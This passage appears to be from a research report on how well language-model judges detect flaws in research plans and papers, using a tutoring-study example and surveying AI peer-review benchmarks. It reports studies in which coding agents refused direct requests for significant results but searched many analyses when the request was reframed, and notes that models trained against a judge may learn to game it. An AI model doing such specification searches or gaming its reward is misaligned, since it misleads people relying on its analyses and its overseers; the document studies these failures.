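| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 8.3% | 39.7% | 18.3% |

All three models did far worse without the hints. Running code helped most on the hardest version, where it roughly doubled the scores, but even then no model reached a third of the available marks.

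Part of the fall may have another cause, since the easier versions also told models what to report, such as confidence intervals, and the marking may have rewarded that. The models are also old, and newer ones probably do better. Still, a hint in a question helps a model in the same way that a criterion naming a confound helps a judge. Checking for "the same teacher takes both classes" is like answering the easiest version of the question, while having to find "overlooked flaws" is something like answering the hardest.

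Du and colleagues also found that a drink's name could outweigh the data about it. They gave models figures on a drink called either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar", which was beneficial in some datasets and harmful in others. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink by its name every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet always called it beneficial. A judge of research plans sees only the plan's description of itself and has no data that could correct a first impression.

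Newer models show a similar gap between spotting a visible problem and working out what causes what. In *SleuthBench*, Jia and Alvarez (2026) planted patterns in public datasets and let six models analyse the data with code. The models answered 83.8% of questions about data quality correctly, but only 41.9% of questions about how much each variable contributed to an outcome.

### Sample size

A sample is too small when the study would probably miss an effect large enough to matter. Statisticians measure this by power, the probability that a study finds a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. They usually express the size as *d*, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives the standard formula for one sample. Comparing two groups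 doubles it:

$$n \text{ per group} = \frac{2\,(z_{\text{significance}} + z_{\text{power}})^2}{d^2}$$

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the first *z* is 1.96, and for 80% power the second is 0.84. With *d* = 0.5, the formula gives 63 pupils per group, and a small correction for the t test makes it 64. The tutoring plan has 25 per group, which gives about 41% power, so the study would probably miss a real effect of this size.

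This calculation is still too generous, because it treats the pupils as independent. Pupils in one class share a teacher, a timetable and each other's company, so their scores tend to move together. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. For classes of *m* pupils, the required sample grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

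Suppose *ρ* is 0.15. With 25 pupils per class, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6. The required sample then rises from 128 pupils to about 590, or 24 classes, 12 with the program and 12 without. The plan's 50 pupils provide about as much information as 11 independent ones.

| Effect size *d* | Pupils per group, if independent | Total pupils, in classes of 25 | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 394 | 3,625 | 146 |
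| 0.5 | 64 | 589 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 26 | 239 | 10 |

The smaller class counts are somewhat too low, since ten classes give only a rough idea of how much classes vary. The number of classes needed also depends heavily on *ρ*. For *d* = 0.5, the school needs 12 classes if *ρ* is 0.05 and 36 if it is 0.25.

A computer can do all of this without error, but it can't supply *d*. Suppose the plan's writer knows that the school has two classes of 25 and adds this sentence: "Assuming an effect size of 0.8, 25 pupils per group provide 80% power." For *d* = 0.8 the formula gives 24.5, which rounds up to 25, so a judge who checked the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. But the writer chose the effect size that makes the available sample sufficient. If the true effect is 0.3, the study has less than a 20% chance of finding it, even before allowing for classes.

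*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) reports a required sample of 138, from a power calculation that used an effect size of 0.3 because the researchers had no strong expectation about the real one. The formula gives 138 per group for a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only, and 175 for the more common two-sided test. A program could point this out instantly, but someone would still have to decide whether a one-sided test suited the question and whether 0.3 was a sensible choice.

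A better criterion therefore covers where the effect size comes from. It could come from earlier trials of similar programs, which the judge would need to know, or it could be the smallest gain that would justify the program's cost, which a school can decide without any data. Simulating pupils with a language model is not a safe way to estimate it. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that model-generated responses vary much less than human ones, so putting their statistics into a power formula makes a far smaller sample look adequate.

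Models also seem to need help with the arithmetic. *Developing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Using One Million Clinical Trials* (2025) tested models on several parts of trial design. The best model described the patient groups and their treatments with 86% accuracy, but sample size was particularly difficult for all the models.

A natural remedy is to connect the model to statistical software. In *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a tool in which a language model interprets the question and a statistical engine does the calculation. They randomly assigned 36 people, about half of them statisticians, to use either the tool or ordinary resources such as textbooks, software and search engines. Among completed answers, 94.1% of sample sizes were correct with the tool and 55.4% without it.

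That is a large improvement, but the eight test problems were standard, and none involved clusters such as school classes. The problems also supplied the inputs the calculation needed. When users don't know the effect size, the tool can suggest a reasonable assumption, which may be useful but could also make a guess look better supported than it is.

### Statistics

An analysis misapplies statistics when its stated error rates don't hold for the data the design would produce. A test at the 5% level should give a significant result in at most 5% of studies where no effect exists. The tutoring plan could break this rule in three ways.

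The analysis is certainly wrong to treat pupils as independent. The t test compares the difference between the two classes with the variation among pupils inside each class, and ignores the variation from one class to another. If *ρ* is 0.15 and the program does nothing, the test will report a significant difference nearly 40% of the time. Doubling both classes to 50 pupils raises the rate to about 53%, because the estimated standard error shrinks while any difference the teachers may have caused remains. No other test would fix the problem, because with one class per group the data contain no information about how much classes differ when they are taught the same way.

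Models can recognize this kind of error when someone points them towards it. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, gave six models a paper on gesture recognition. Its researchers had filmed six people and apparently split the individual frames at random between training and testing, so the system was tested on people it had already seen. Its 99% accuracy therefore showed little about how well it would recognize gestures from new people. All six models identified the problem, but the prompt had told them to examine the evaluation and decide whether it was free from this type of leak. Varga also used only one paper, so the result doesn't show how often the models would wrongly report a leak in a sound study.

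The second way is to measure several outcomes and report whichever one improves. If the school also recorded homework marks, attendance, confidence and reading scores, it would have five chances of a false alarm. With five independent outcomes, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 23%, and with 20 it is 64%. If the outcomes are related, the probability is lower but still above 5%. A written criterion deals with this quite well, because a judge can check whether the plan names one main outcome or adjusts for the number of tests. But if the plan leaves out an outcome, someone can find it only by later comparing the finished study with the plan.

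The third way is to choose the analysis after seeing the data. The school might drop pupils who missed lessons, adjust for earlier marks, or analyse improvement instead of final scores. Three such yes-or-no choices give eight analyses, and ten give 1,024. Each may be defensible, but a researcher who sees the results before choosing can often find one that favours the hypothesis.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) shows how much an analyst's choices can affect whether a hypothesis appears to be supported. Models ran almost 5,000 complete analyses of three datasets. Each model was given the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and made all the other choices itself. The prompts ranged from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that encouraged the model to keep trying analyses until something supported it. The share of analyses that supported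 the hypothesis differed between these two prompts by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

A second model audited every analysis, with access to the full record of the work. It rejected about a third of them, including 57% of those written under the most encouraging prompt. Among the analyses that passed, the prompt still shifted the conclusions. The auditor could remove bad analyses, but a valid analysis can still be the most convenient of many valid ones. A plan that states only its hypothesis, data and main quantity therefore leaves many valid analyses to choose from.

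It is less clear whether a criterion can list the choices in advance. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 AI agents tested six hypotheses on the same stock-market data. Most of the disagreement came from a few choices, and a single choice could account for nearly all of it. Fixing that choice would remove most of the freedom, but someone has to know which one it is. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the decisions that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their models' work fell outside a fixed list of categories, and that one of these unlisted decisions changed a conclusion.

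Good wording can hide this fault too. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents refused direct requests for significant results but searched through many analyses when the prompt presented the search as a way to report uncertainty. In a research plan, "We will explore alternative specifications to assess robustness" could be a careful promise or permission for the same kind of search.

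A judge can also find faults that don't exist. Balani and Panda gave a model summaries of results whose correct interpretation they knew. When the results showed a real effect and the prompt was neutral, the model reached the right conclusion in all 30 attempts. When the prompt told it to look only for weaknesses, it wrongly cast doubt on the effect in 29 of 30. Goel and colleagues' judge also has to list weaknesses before giving its verdicts, though its instructions are much less one-sided. A rubric that rewards severity could produce a strict but inaccurate judge.

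The same model never misread a confounded result under any of the prompts, which is better than the scores Du and colleagues found. But the summaries apparently included a flag showing that the result had failed a robustness check, so the model only had to use a warning it had been given.

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026) also reported that models had persistent trouble with methodological decisions in *StatABench*, a broader test with 404 questions on 18 statistical topics and 30 open-ended modelling tasks. Most of these studies concern models that analyse data or interpret results. Checking a plan is a different task, and it may be harder because there are no results that could look suspicious.

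For the first two faults, simulation can replace much of the judgement. A program generates pupils' scores as if the tutoring had no effect, runs the planned analysis, and repeats this several thousand times. If the analysis reports an effect in far more than 5% of the runs, it is faulty, even if nobody can identify the cause. Adding a real effect to the generated scores lets the same program estimate the power. The plan has to be precise enough to turn into code, which is a useful test in itself. A plan that specifies only "appropriate statistical methods" fails it.

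But the invented pupils have only the properties the programmer gives them. If the program draws 50 independent scores, the t test will produce false alarms 5% of the time and the plan will pass. The fault appears only if the simulation includes differences between classes. A standard simulation for school studies could always include them, but a model that writes its own simulation might repeat the mistake it made in its plan.

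### Unfalsifiable hypotheses

A hypothesis is unfalsifiable when no possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper used falsifiability to distinguish scientific theories from unscientific ones. In an example from *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024), a tropical storm and snowfall in New York within the same hour would contradict meteorology but not astrology.

The tutoring plan's hypothesis is that the program helps pupils who are ready to benefit, but a pupil counts as ready only if their score rises. Even if nobody improved, the school could conclude that the class wasn't ready. The school could make the hypothesis testable by defining readiness before the program starts, such as a score between 40% and 70% on a test in the first week.

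The repair exposes a problem with the sample size. If half the pupils meet the definition, only about 12 in each class provide data relevant to the hypothesis, and the power to detect an effect of 0.5 falls below 25%. The planned t test doesn't analyze those pupils separately, so if the program has an effect of 0.5 on them and none on the rest, the average effect across each class is 0.25 and the power is about 14%.

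For claims about averages, researchers also have to decide in advance which result would refute the claim. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) explains that for Popper, refuting a hypothesis requires a second, testable hypothesis that is incompatible with it, as "some ravens are not black" is with "all ravens are black". This idea doesn't extend directly to hypotheses about probabilities. One pupil who does worse with the program doesn't refute the claim that it raises scores on average. The researchers might instead decide to give up the hypothesis if the 95% confidence interval for the gain lay entirely below 0.2 standard deviations.

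With that rule, the hypothesis is falsifiable, but the tutoring experiment still has little chance of refuting it. With 25 pupils per group, the confidence interval extends about 0.57 standard deviations either side of the estimate, even if the pupils are independent. The program class would have to score 0.37 standard deviations *worse* than the other class for the school to give up the hypothesis. A larger and better-designed study will help, but rewriting the hypothesis won't, so a rubric should treat a weak experiment separately from an unfalsifiable hypothesis.

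The philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of severe testing concerns this second fault. In her view, a result supports a claim only if the claim has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false. In the two-class study, a useless program would still show a significant benefit about 19% of the time. In a study of 24 randomly assigned classes with a suitable analysis, it would do so 2.5% of the time, so the same positive result would be much better evidence. But the calculation covers only the errors someone has built into it, and the 19% accounts for differences between classes but not for the extra practice.

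Severity also matters for negative results. If a study with 41% power finds nothing, the program hasn't passed or failed a serious test. Models can miss this. When Balani and Panda gave their model an inconclusive result from a small sample and asked it to search for signs of significance, all 30 responses overstated what the result showed. Most correctly refused to claim an effect but presented the result as good evidence that there was none.

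Few studies have tested whether a model can judge falsifiability. The closest is *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), in which four models wrote 800 proposals for machine-learning research. Each proposal had to describe a gap in the literature, a hypothesis, the smallest experiment that could test it, a decisive measure, and one result that would support the hypothesis and one that would reject it. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged pairs of proposals in both orders.

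To check the judge, Wang, Yuan and colleagues damaged only the falsifiability of one proposal in each of 20 cases. When the damage was obvious, the judge preferred the intact version in all 40 comparisons. When the damage was subtle, it still preferred the intact version on balance, but much less reliably, and the average loss on a four-point falsifiability score shrank from about two points to less than one. Harmless rewording had no effect, which suggests the judge was responding to the content.

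The damaged proposals were artificial. Among the models' own proposals, the judge rated one above the other on falsifiability in only 33 of 180 judgments. The falsifiability scores given by three computer-science students also didn't distinguish winning proposals from losing ones. Wang, Yuan and colleagues conclude that the proposals had generally met a minimum standard for falsifiability, which is plausible because the instructions required every proposal to name a falsifying result.

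A plan can also name a falsifying result without being falsifiable. "The hypothesis is false if pupils who are ready to benefit do not improve" describes a result that can never occur if the plan counts pupils as ready only when they improve. A criterion has to require both a falsifying result and definitions that the researchers can apply before they see the outcome. Applying this criterion takes careful reading more than knowledge of schools, and the judge cannot replace that reading with a calculation.

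### Which flaws a rule can settle

Sample size is the easiest of the five to check by rule. Once the plan gives an effect size, a class size and an intraclass correlation, a program can compute the statistical power, and a written criterion can require a source for each number. The judge only has to decide whether the sources fit the study.

Simulation can catch misapplied statistics, such as treating dependent pupils as independent or failing to account for multiple outcomes, if it reproduces the structure of the design. A criterion can also require the plan to commit to the main analytic choices, though no list will cover every choice.

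Unfalsifiable hypotheses are moderately hard to detect with a rubric. A criterion can require the plan to name a result that would falsify its hypothesis, and the same wording works for almost any subject. But only a reader can tell whether that result could really occur.

Flawed controls are harder to detect because the right comparison depends on the claim. A rubric writer who knows the claim can name what the groups must have in common, such as practice time. With a general rubric, the judge needs to know what else in the treatment might produce the effect.

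Confounds are the hardest flaws to detect because the list of possible ones is endless and a calculation can test only those that someone has named. In a school study, randomly assigning enough classes protects against differences that existed beforehand, including those nobody thought of, and a judge can check for random assignment by reading the plan. It doesn't protect against differences that arise later, such as weaker pupils dropping out of one group, and many research questions don't allow it.

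## How well language models find flaws in research papers

A judge applying a criterion such as "no overlooked flaws" has to find any flaws by itself. The second premise in the case for rubric rewards relies on this ability. Most of the evidence about the ability comes from finished papers: researchers have a model review a paper with a known flaw and check whether the review mentions that flaw.

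In 2025, Dycke and Gurevych found that damaging a paper's reasoning had no measurable effect on the reviews models wrote, but in three tests from 2026, the best systems caught roughly 70% to 80% of planted errors. Models improved in the meantime, which may explain some of the difference, but the tests also used different kinds of flaw and gave the models different tasks.

### Where the known flaws come from

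Researchers can test a model by planting a flaw in a good paper. Suppose a school tested the tutoring program on 24 randomly assigned classes and published the result. Changing "we assigned classes at random" to "the head teacher chose the classes" would ruin the study, and whoever made the change would know what was wrong and where. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which describes a system for planting contradictions, adds that a model with internet access can't look up a newly invented flaw.

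Researchers who test models on planted errors also decide how hard those errors are to find. When Litvak (2026) first planted errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, models found nearly all of them, and it took several attempts to make the errors subtle enough. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used two models to plant errors and discarded any error that the model that planted it could find when told the paper contained one. After this and other filters, 39% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and 7% of GPT-5's remained. Detection rates for planted errors can be used to compare models, but they are a poor guide to how many natural errors a model would catch.

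Papers that their authors have corrected or withdrawn contain real errors, mostly of kinds that a critic can prove. Authors will usually concede a wrong sign in an equation but can dispute a claim that their control group was poor. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a test built from 91 errors in 83 papers that the papers' authors had acknowledged. Of these errors, 37 are wrong equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated or manipulated images, and 18 are mismatched data. Only two concern experimental set-up, the category that includes missing controls. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) uses 245 withdrawn papers, about four fifths of them in mathematics or physics.

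Human reviews are a third source, and reviewers comment on missing baselines, narrow datasets and other design weaknesses. But reviews don't list every flaw in a paper, and some of their complaints may be matters of taste. LimitGen, a benchmark by Xu and colleagues, uses both reviews and planted flaws. Half of it consists of 1,000 conference submissions with the weaknesses that reviewers listed. The other half has 1,000 examples in which GPT-4o edited a paper to introduce one of 11 limitations, for instance by removing an ablation study. Human experts chose limitations that suited each paper and checked the results.

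LimitGen specifies which aspect of the paper the model should examine, such as experimental design, so the model gets more help than a judge applying the criterion "no overlooked flaws". People scored each of the models' comments on the reviewed papers before seeing the reviews, because a model can make a fair point that the reviewers missed.

### Damaged reasoning and harmless edits

Most tests count how often a review mentions a particular flaw. Dycke and Gurevych instead measured whether reviews of a damaged paper became more critical at all. They took 133 papers that AI conferences had accepted and had GPT-4o-mini make 391 versions with damaged reasoning. Each version has one of three faults:

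- The overall finding claims too much. The edit turns a correlation into a cause, reverses cause and effect, or drops a condition.
- A conclusion cites a result that the experiments never produced.
- A changed result no longer supports the conclusion, for example because a large improvement has become a marginal one.

Another 540 versions had harmless edits, such as British instead of American spelling, typos or a different layout. Reviews vary whenever the text changes, so these versions show how much variation to expect from harmless edits alone.

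The reviewing systems included general models given short or detailed instructions, a system of several models working together, and two models trained on human reviews. Dycke and Gurevych compared each review of an altered paper with the same system's review of the original. They measured changes in the number of soundness-related topics covered, the share of positive statements, and the score. No system's reviews changed significantly more for the damaged versions than for the harmless ones on any of the three measures.

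To make sure that the measures could pick up a reaction, they simulated an ideal reviewer. It reworded an ordinary review of the original paper and, for each damaged version, added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score. Its reviews of damaged papers did differ significantly on all three measures. The size of a reviewer's reaction can be written as

$$z = \frac{|\text{average change after damage} - \text{average change after harmless edits}|}{\text{standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits}}$$

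On average over the three measures, *z* was 1.70 for the ideal reviewer and 0.13 for the best real system.

The reviews varied so much that the test could have missed a weak reaction to the flaws. When Dycke and Gurevych compared the points in a system's reviews of the same paper before and after harmless edits, between 27% and 57% of the points appeared in both, depending on the system. By a rough calculation that treats all 931 versions as independent, a test of this size would usually detect a *z* of about 0.2. If a system responded to each flaw it found as strongly as the ideal reviewer did, it would reach 0.2 by finding about 12% of the flaws. So the systems can't have found half of the flaws and responded as strongly as the ideal reviewer did, but they may have found one in ten, or found more and hardly changed their reviews.

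The edits also did not change the experimental designs. In a paper on tutoring, for example, they would change what the school claimed about its classes but not how it formed them. Some edits were also mild. Three researchers checked a sample with the changes highlighted and judged that 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but their agreement was only 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

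Contrary to what Dycke and Gurevych argue, a system that fails this test won't necessarily fail on real papers, because a real paper can have a much cruder flaw than an unjustified "significant". The models tested, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result applies to an earlier generation.

### Asking for a review and asking for errors

A model writing an ordinary review has to weigh novelty, clarity and other qualities, and may leave out a flaw. For *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) wrote 13 short papers, each with one deliberate error. Xi and colleagues report that GPT-4 struggled to find the errors when asked to review the papers but did better when asked to look for errors.

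In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors concerned mathematics, numbers, citations and general matters such as contradictions between the methods and the results. They gave each model either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions on what to check.

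| Errors caught | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed instructions | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

The instructions helped the weaker models most. They didn't need to be so long, since GPT-5.5 scored 68.9% on astrophysics and 76.1% on machine learning with a concise version. A rubric's criteria and guidelines serve much the same purpose as these instructions, so a judge with a rubric should find more flaws than the same model writing a general review.

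However, a model may ignore an instruction to check something. Claude Code, a coding agent that ran the same Claude model, had the detailed instructions and access to the cited papers but never retrieved one. It caught 26.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, Zubeldia and colleagues' own reviewing system, always reads the cited papers and caught 46.7%.

Claude Code wrote and ran scripts to check numbers. It caught 91.1% of the numerical errors in astrophysics, compared with 79.1% for the same model without tools. This suggests that the training program should run a power calculation on every research plan instead of letting the judge decide whether to run one.

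### Older and newer models

The lowest detection rates come mostly from models that are now old. On SPOT, OpenAI's o3 caught 21.1% of the errors, and none of the other nine models caught more than about 10%. Zhang and Abernethy let the same version of o3 report up to five problems per paper, and it identified the authors' stated error in 48.2% of papers.

Part of that difference comes from the kinds of error. o3 caught 62.6% of SPOT's wrong equations and proofs within four attempts, but none of the duplicated images. The papers Zhang and Abernethy used were mostly mathematical, which favored o3.

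Scores also depend on which model does the marking. Zhang and Abernethy had two models decide whether a reported problem matched the known error, and counted it only if both agreed. o3 would have scored 80.4% if Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the only marker, and 50.2% if o3 had marked its own answers. Gemini sometimes guessed that an error in an unnumbered equation was the one the authors had reported in equation 13.

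Xi and colleagues tested models from later in 2025 on 713 altered versions of conference papers, each with one planted error that undermined a central claim. A model could list up to ten suspicious passages, in order of importance. GPT-5's list included the error in 39.1% of cases, but its first choice was right in only 9.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's full list included the error in 21.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 19.8%. These rates are low partly because Xi and colleagues had removed the errors that were easy to find.

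Models from 2026 do considerably better. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. Their best result came from GPT-5.5 running inside OpenAIReview, a program that reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and GPT-5.5 again performed best.

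| Test | Known errors | Best system | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91, acknowledged by authors | o3 | 21.1% |
| Zhang and Abernethy | From 245 withdrawn papers | o3 | 48.2% |
| Xi and colleagues | 713, planted and filtered for difficulty | GPT-5 | 39.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Planted, eight fields | GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview | 71.6% |
| Litvak | 100, planted, psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
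| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177, planted, astrophysics | Skepthical | 70.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180, planted, machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 81.1% |

The table can't show how much of the rise comes from better models, because the tests use different errors and marking. It does show that models can find some flaws.

Different models also catch different errors. Together, the systems in Litvak's test caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the six models that Nguyen and colleagues ran inside OpenAIReview caught 83.3%. Training could therefore use several judges, but combining their reports would also combine their mistakes.

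### Recalling a fact and following an argument

Dycke and Gurevych attribute their result to the difference between remembering facts and following an argument. A model can notice a mistake in the softmax formula, a standard equation in machine learning, mostly by remembering the formula, but it has to follow a paper's argument to notice that the results don't support the conclusion. They think earlier tests found hit rates of around 40% because those tests rewarded memory.

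They attribute the 40% figure to GPT-4o-mini, citing Zhang and Abernethy. But that study tested o4-mini, a different model that works through a problem before answering, and it scored 38.0%. Some of the gap between the two studies may therefore come from the difference in models. Much of Zhang and Abernethy's material was also mathematical, and finding a mistake in a proof takes more than memory.

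Zubeldia and colleagues' results on citation errors are better evidence for the role of memory. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 57.8% of the errors in machine learning but only 18.2% of those in astrophysics. General knowledge of the field, such as which paper introduced a famous method, was enough to catch 14 of the 45 errors in machine learning but only 4 of 45 in astrophysics. A model judging research plans would probably have the same advantage in fields its training covered well, where it could recall the usual controls and objections.

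Newer models have improved enough at the other skill to put Dycke and Gurevych's conclusion in doubt. Faulty reasoning was one kind of error that Nguyen and colleagues planted. A single request to review the whole paper caught 36.8% of the reasoning errors, and OpenAIReview caught 68.4%. Zubeldia and colleagues' general errors include references to evidence that doesn't exist, which is very close to one of Dycke and Gurevych's edits. GPT-5.5 caught about two thirds of the general errors in both fields when given only a one-sentence request for a referee report.

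The comparison is loose because that category also includes typos and explicit contradictions. Neither study compared damaged papers with harmlessly edited ones, so they don't show whether the models' overall verdicts also changed. Still, the strongest models can evidently follow an argument well enough to notice many of the places where it fails.

### False alarms

A judge that reported a flaw in every plan would catch every flaw and be useless for training. Suppose a plan loses credit for a criterion whenever the judge reports a flaw. If the judge does this for a share *h* of flawed plans and a share *f* of sound ones, flawed plans receive credit with probability 1 − *h* and sound plans with probability 1 − *f*. The average advantage of a sound plan is

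$$(1 - f) - (1 - h) = h - f$$

If the judge faults 70% of flawed plans, the advantage is 0.6 when it also faults 10% of sound plans, but only 0.1 when it faults 60% of them.

Dycke and Gurevych measured something close to this difference by comparing reactions to damaged and harmless versions of papers. Most of the other studies report how often a model named the planted flaw. A model could name the flaw in every damaged paper and still give damaged and sound papers the same verdict, if it made some other serious complaint about every sound one.

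Litvak counted the systems' comments but didn't check them for false alarms. The system that caught 71 errors made 512 comments on the ten papers, and the one that caught 30 made 125. Some of the extra comments may be correct, because the original papers had flaws of their own.

The older studies estimated precision, the share of a model's reports that are correct. On SPOT, o3's precision was 6.1%, or about 15 wrong reports for every correct one. Son and colleagues counted any report that didn't match an error on their list as wrong, even if it identified a genuine flaw that nobody had recorded, though they considered such cases very unlikely.

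Zhang and Abernethy had two models check each report against the paper, and 29.5% of o3's reports were accepted by both. When o3 acted as a judge, it accepted only 36.9% of the problems it had reported as a reviewer. If o3 supplied the reward, the reward would depend heavily on whether the training program used o3's first list of problems or had o3 check them.

Newer models appear more precise. Zubeldia and colleagues ran their systems on unaltered copies of the 30 papers and had other models and software check the clear objections. For most systems, fewer than 10% of those objections were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were false most often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

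Users of OpenAIReview were less satisfied. In a public trial that covered 1,100 papers, they liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked, but most of their complaints were about false alarms and trivial points. This is compatible with the finding by Zubeldia and colleagues, who counted an objection as false only if it was clearly wrong, because a trivial objection can be correct. With the one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 raised almost nine objections per unaltered machine-learning paper.

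Trivial objections matter in a scheme like that of Goel and colleagues, where a plan loses credit for a criterion if it violates any one of seven guidelines. If the judge reported a false or trivial violation of each guideline 3% of the time, independently of the others, a sound plan would lose credit for 19% of the criteria it should meet (1 − 0.97<sup>7</sup>).

Counting objections may preserve more information than failing a paper for any objection. Nguyen and colleagues ran OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 on conference papers that had done well or badly by citations, awards or reviewers' scores. The stronger papers received 15.8 comments on average and the weaker ones 22.2. In pairs of one stronger and one weaker paper, the weaker one received more comments 83% of the time. A judge that failed every paper with a comment would have failed nearly all of both groups. However, citations, awards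 and reviewers' scores are only loosely related to soundness. A model trained to draw fewer comments could also learn to write plans that offer less to comment on.

Consistency matters too, because training compares plans within a group. If a judge catches a flaw in one plan and misses the same flaw in the next, the difference in reward is noise. On SPOT, o3 caught 18.4% of the errors in a single run but 37.8% in at least one of four runs, so further runs often caught errors that the first had missed. Litvak ran newer models three times on the same papers and found that repetition added nothing, which suggests that these models miss the same flaws more consistently. Consistent misses add less noise, but they also mean that the reward never discourages those flaws.

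### How human reviewers compare

Long before language models could write reviews, Godlee and colleagues (1998) and Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested human reviewers in this way at the *British Medical Journal*, sending them manuscripts with planted errors. Xi and colleagues cite controlled studies in which experts overlooked major errors and recommended accepting the paper.

A model that misses 30% of planted errors isn't necessarily worse than a person, since people miss errors too. A fair comparison would give both the same papers and the same task, because models detect fewer errors when asked for a general review. Xi and colleagues mention evidence that people also assess each criterion less well when they judge several at once. Reviewers' oversights are one reason their reviews make a poor answer key, and a model that reports something they didn't may well be right.

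A journal also has safeguards that a rubric reward usually lacks. The journal normally consults more than one reviewer, an editor weighs their objections, and the authors can reply to a mistaken one. In training, a single judge's mistaken objection directly affects the reward.

### From papers to plans

Research plans are much shorter than papers. Goel and colleagues limited plans to 750 words, whereas the papers in SPOT average almost 13,000 tokens (words or word fragments). A model judging a plan is therefore less likely to lose track of the text, and reading passage by passage would probably help it less than it helped Nguyen and colleagues' reviewers.

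A short plan also contains fewer clues. Many planted errors contradict something elsewhere in the paper, such as percentages that add up to more than 100 or an abstract that doesn't match the results. If the school published its study of two classes, a table might show that the program class had higher marks beforehand, and the gain in scores might look implausibly large for eight weeks of practice. The plan contains no such table and no results, so the judge has to imagine what could go wrong.

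Many flaws in a research plan are omissions, which models are worst at noticing. Every system in Litvak's test missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. Litvak had removed two things from one paper, the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions and the details of preregistration (a public record of the plan made before the study). No system flagged either omission. Litvak compares this with AbsenceBench, a test in which models were bad at identifying removed passages even when they were given the original document.

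A 750-word plan can't cover everything, so an omission often isn't a mistake. When the tutoring plan omits the comparison class's practice time, the judge has to decide whether the writer forgot it or ran out of space. A judge that treats omissions as flaws will fault many sound plans and encourage models to mention every safeguard briefly.

There is less evidence on how well models find design flaws than the large tests suggest. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls and the adequacy of experiments because such faults rarely have a clear right answer. SPOT has only two errors of this type. Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in experimental design and analysis, but their 71.6% figure also covers mathematics, false claims and faulty reasoning. Ebadian and colleagues created flawed designs that are closer to research plans, but their models had to choose between two designs instead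 of searching one for faults.

The 70% figures come from leading models, but training often uses a cheaper judge because the judge has to assess thousands of plans. Goel and colleagues, for example, used a copy of the untrained model. When Nguyen and colleagues asked models to review the whole paper in a single request, GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the planted errors, the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B caught 31.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 14.7%.

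Training a small model specifically to review papers doesn't necessarily solve this. Zubeldia and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter OpenReviewer and a 14-billion-parameter detector from PaperAudit-Bench, a benchmark of errors that Tu and colleagues (2026) inserted into machine-learning papers. Both models caught less than 3% of the errors, even in machine learning, their specialty.

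## Whether judges prefer the sounder of two designs

A judge that notices a flaw still has to decide how much it matters. A judge of the tutoring plan might note that each class has its own teacher and that the plan never says which room they use, then treat both as minor. It would have detected the confound, the difference in teachers, but barely lowered the plan's score for it.

The tests with planted errors in papers mostly can't reveal this problem, because they measure whether a review mentions the error. Ebadian and colleagues showed models two experiment designs, one with a planted flaw, and asked which was more methodologically sound. To do well, a model has to base its answer on the flaw.

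### Pairs that differ in one flaw

The designs come from 981 papers that leading machine-learning conferences selected for special presentation between 2024 and 2026. For each chosen experiment, a language model listed the setup, data, procedure, controls and measures, and marked as unspecified anything the paper left out. The model then turned the list into a design, planned a flaw, and edited a copy of the design to include the flaw. The typical design has about 1,050 words, and the typical edit changes 2% of them.

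Suppose the original design tests the tutoring program in 24 randomly assigned classes, using an exam the school has set for years. The edited version might change only the exam, replacing it with the program's own final quiz, which favours pupils who have practised on the program.

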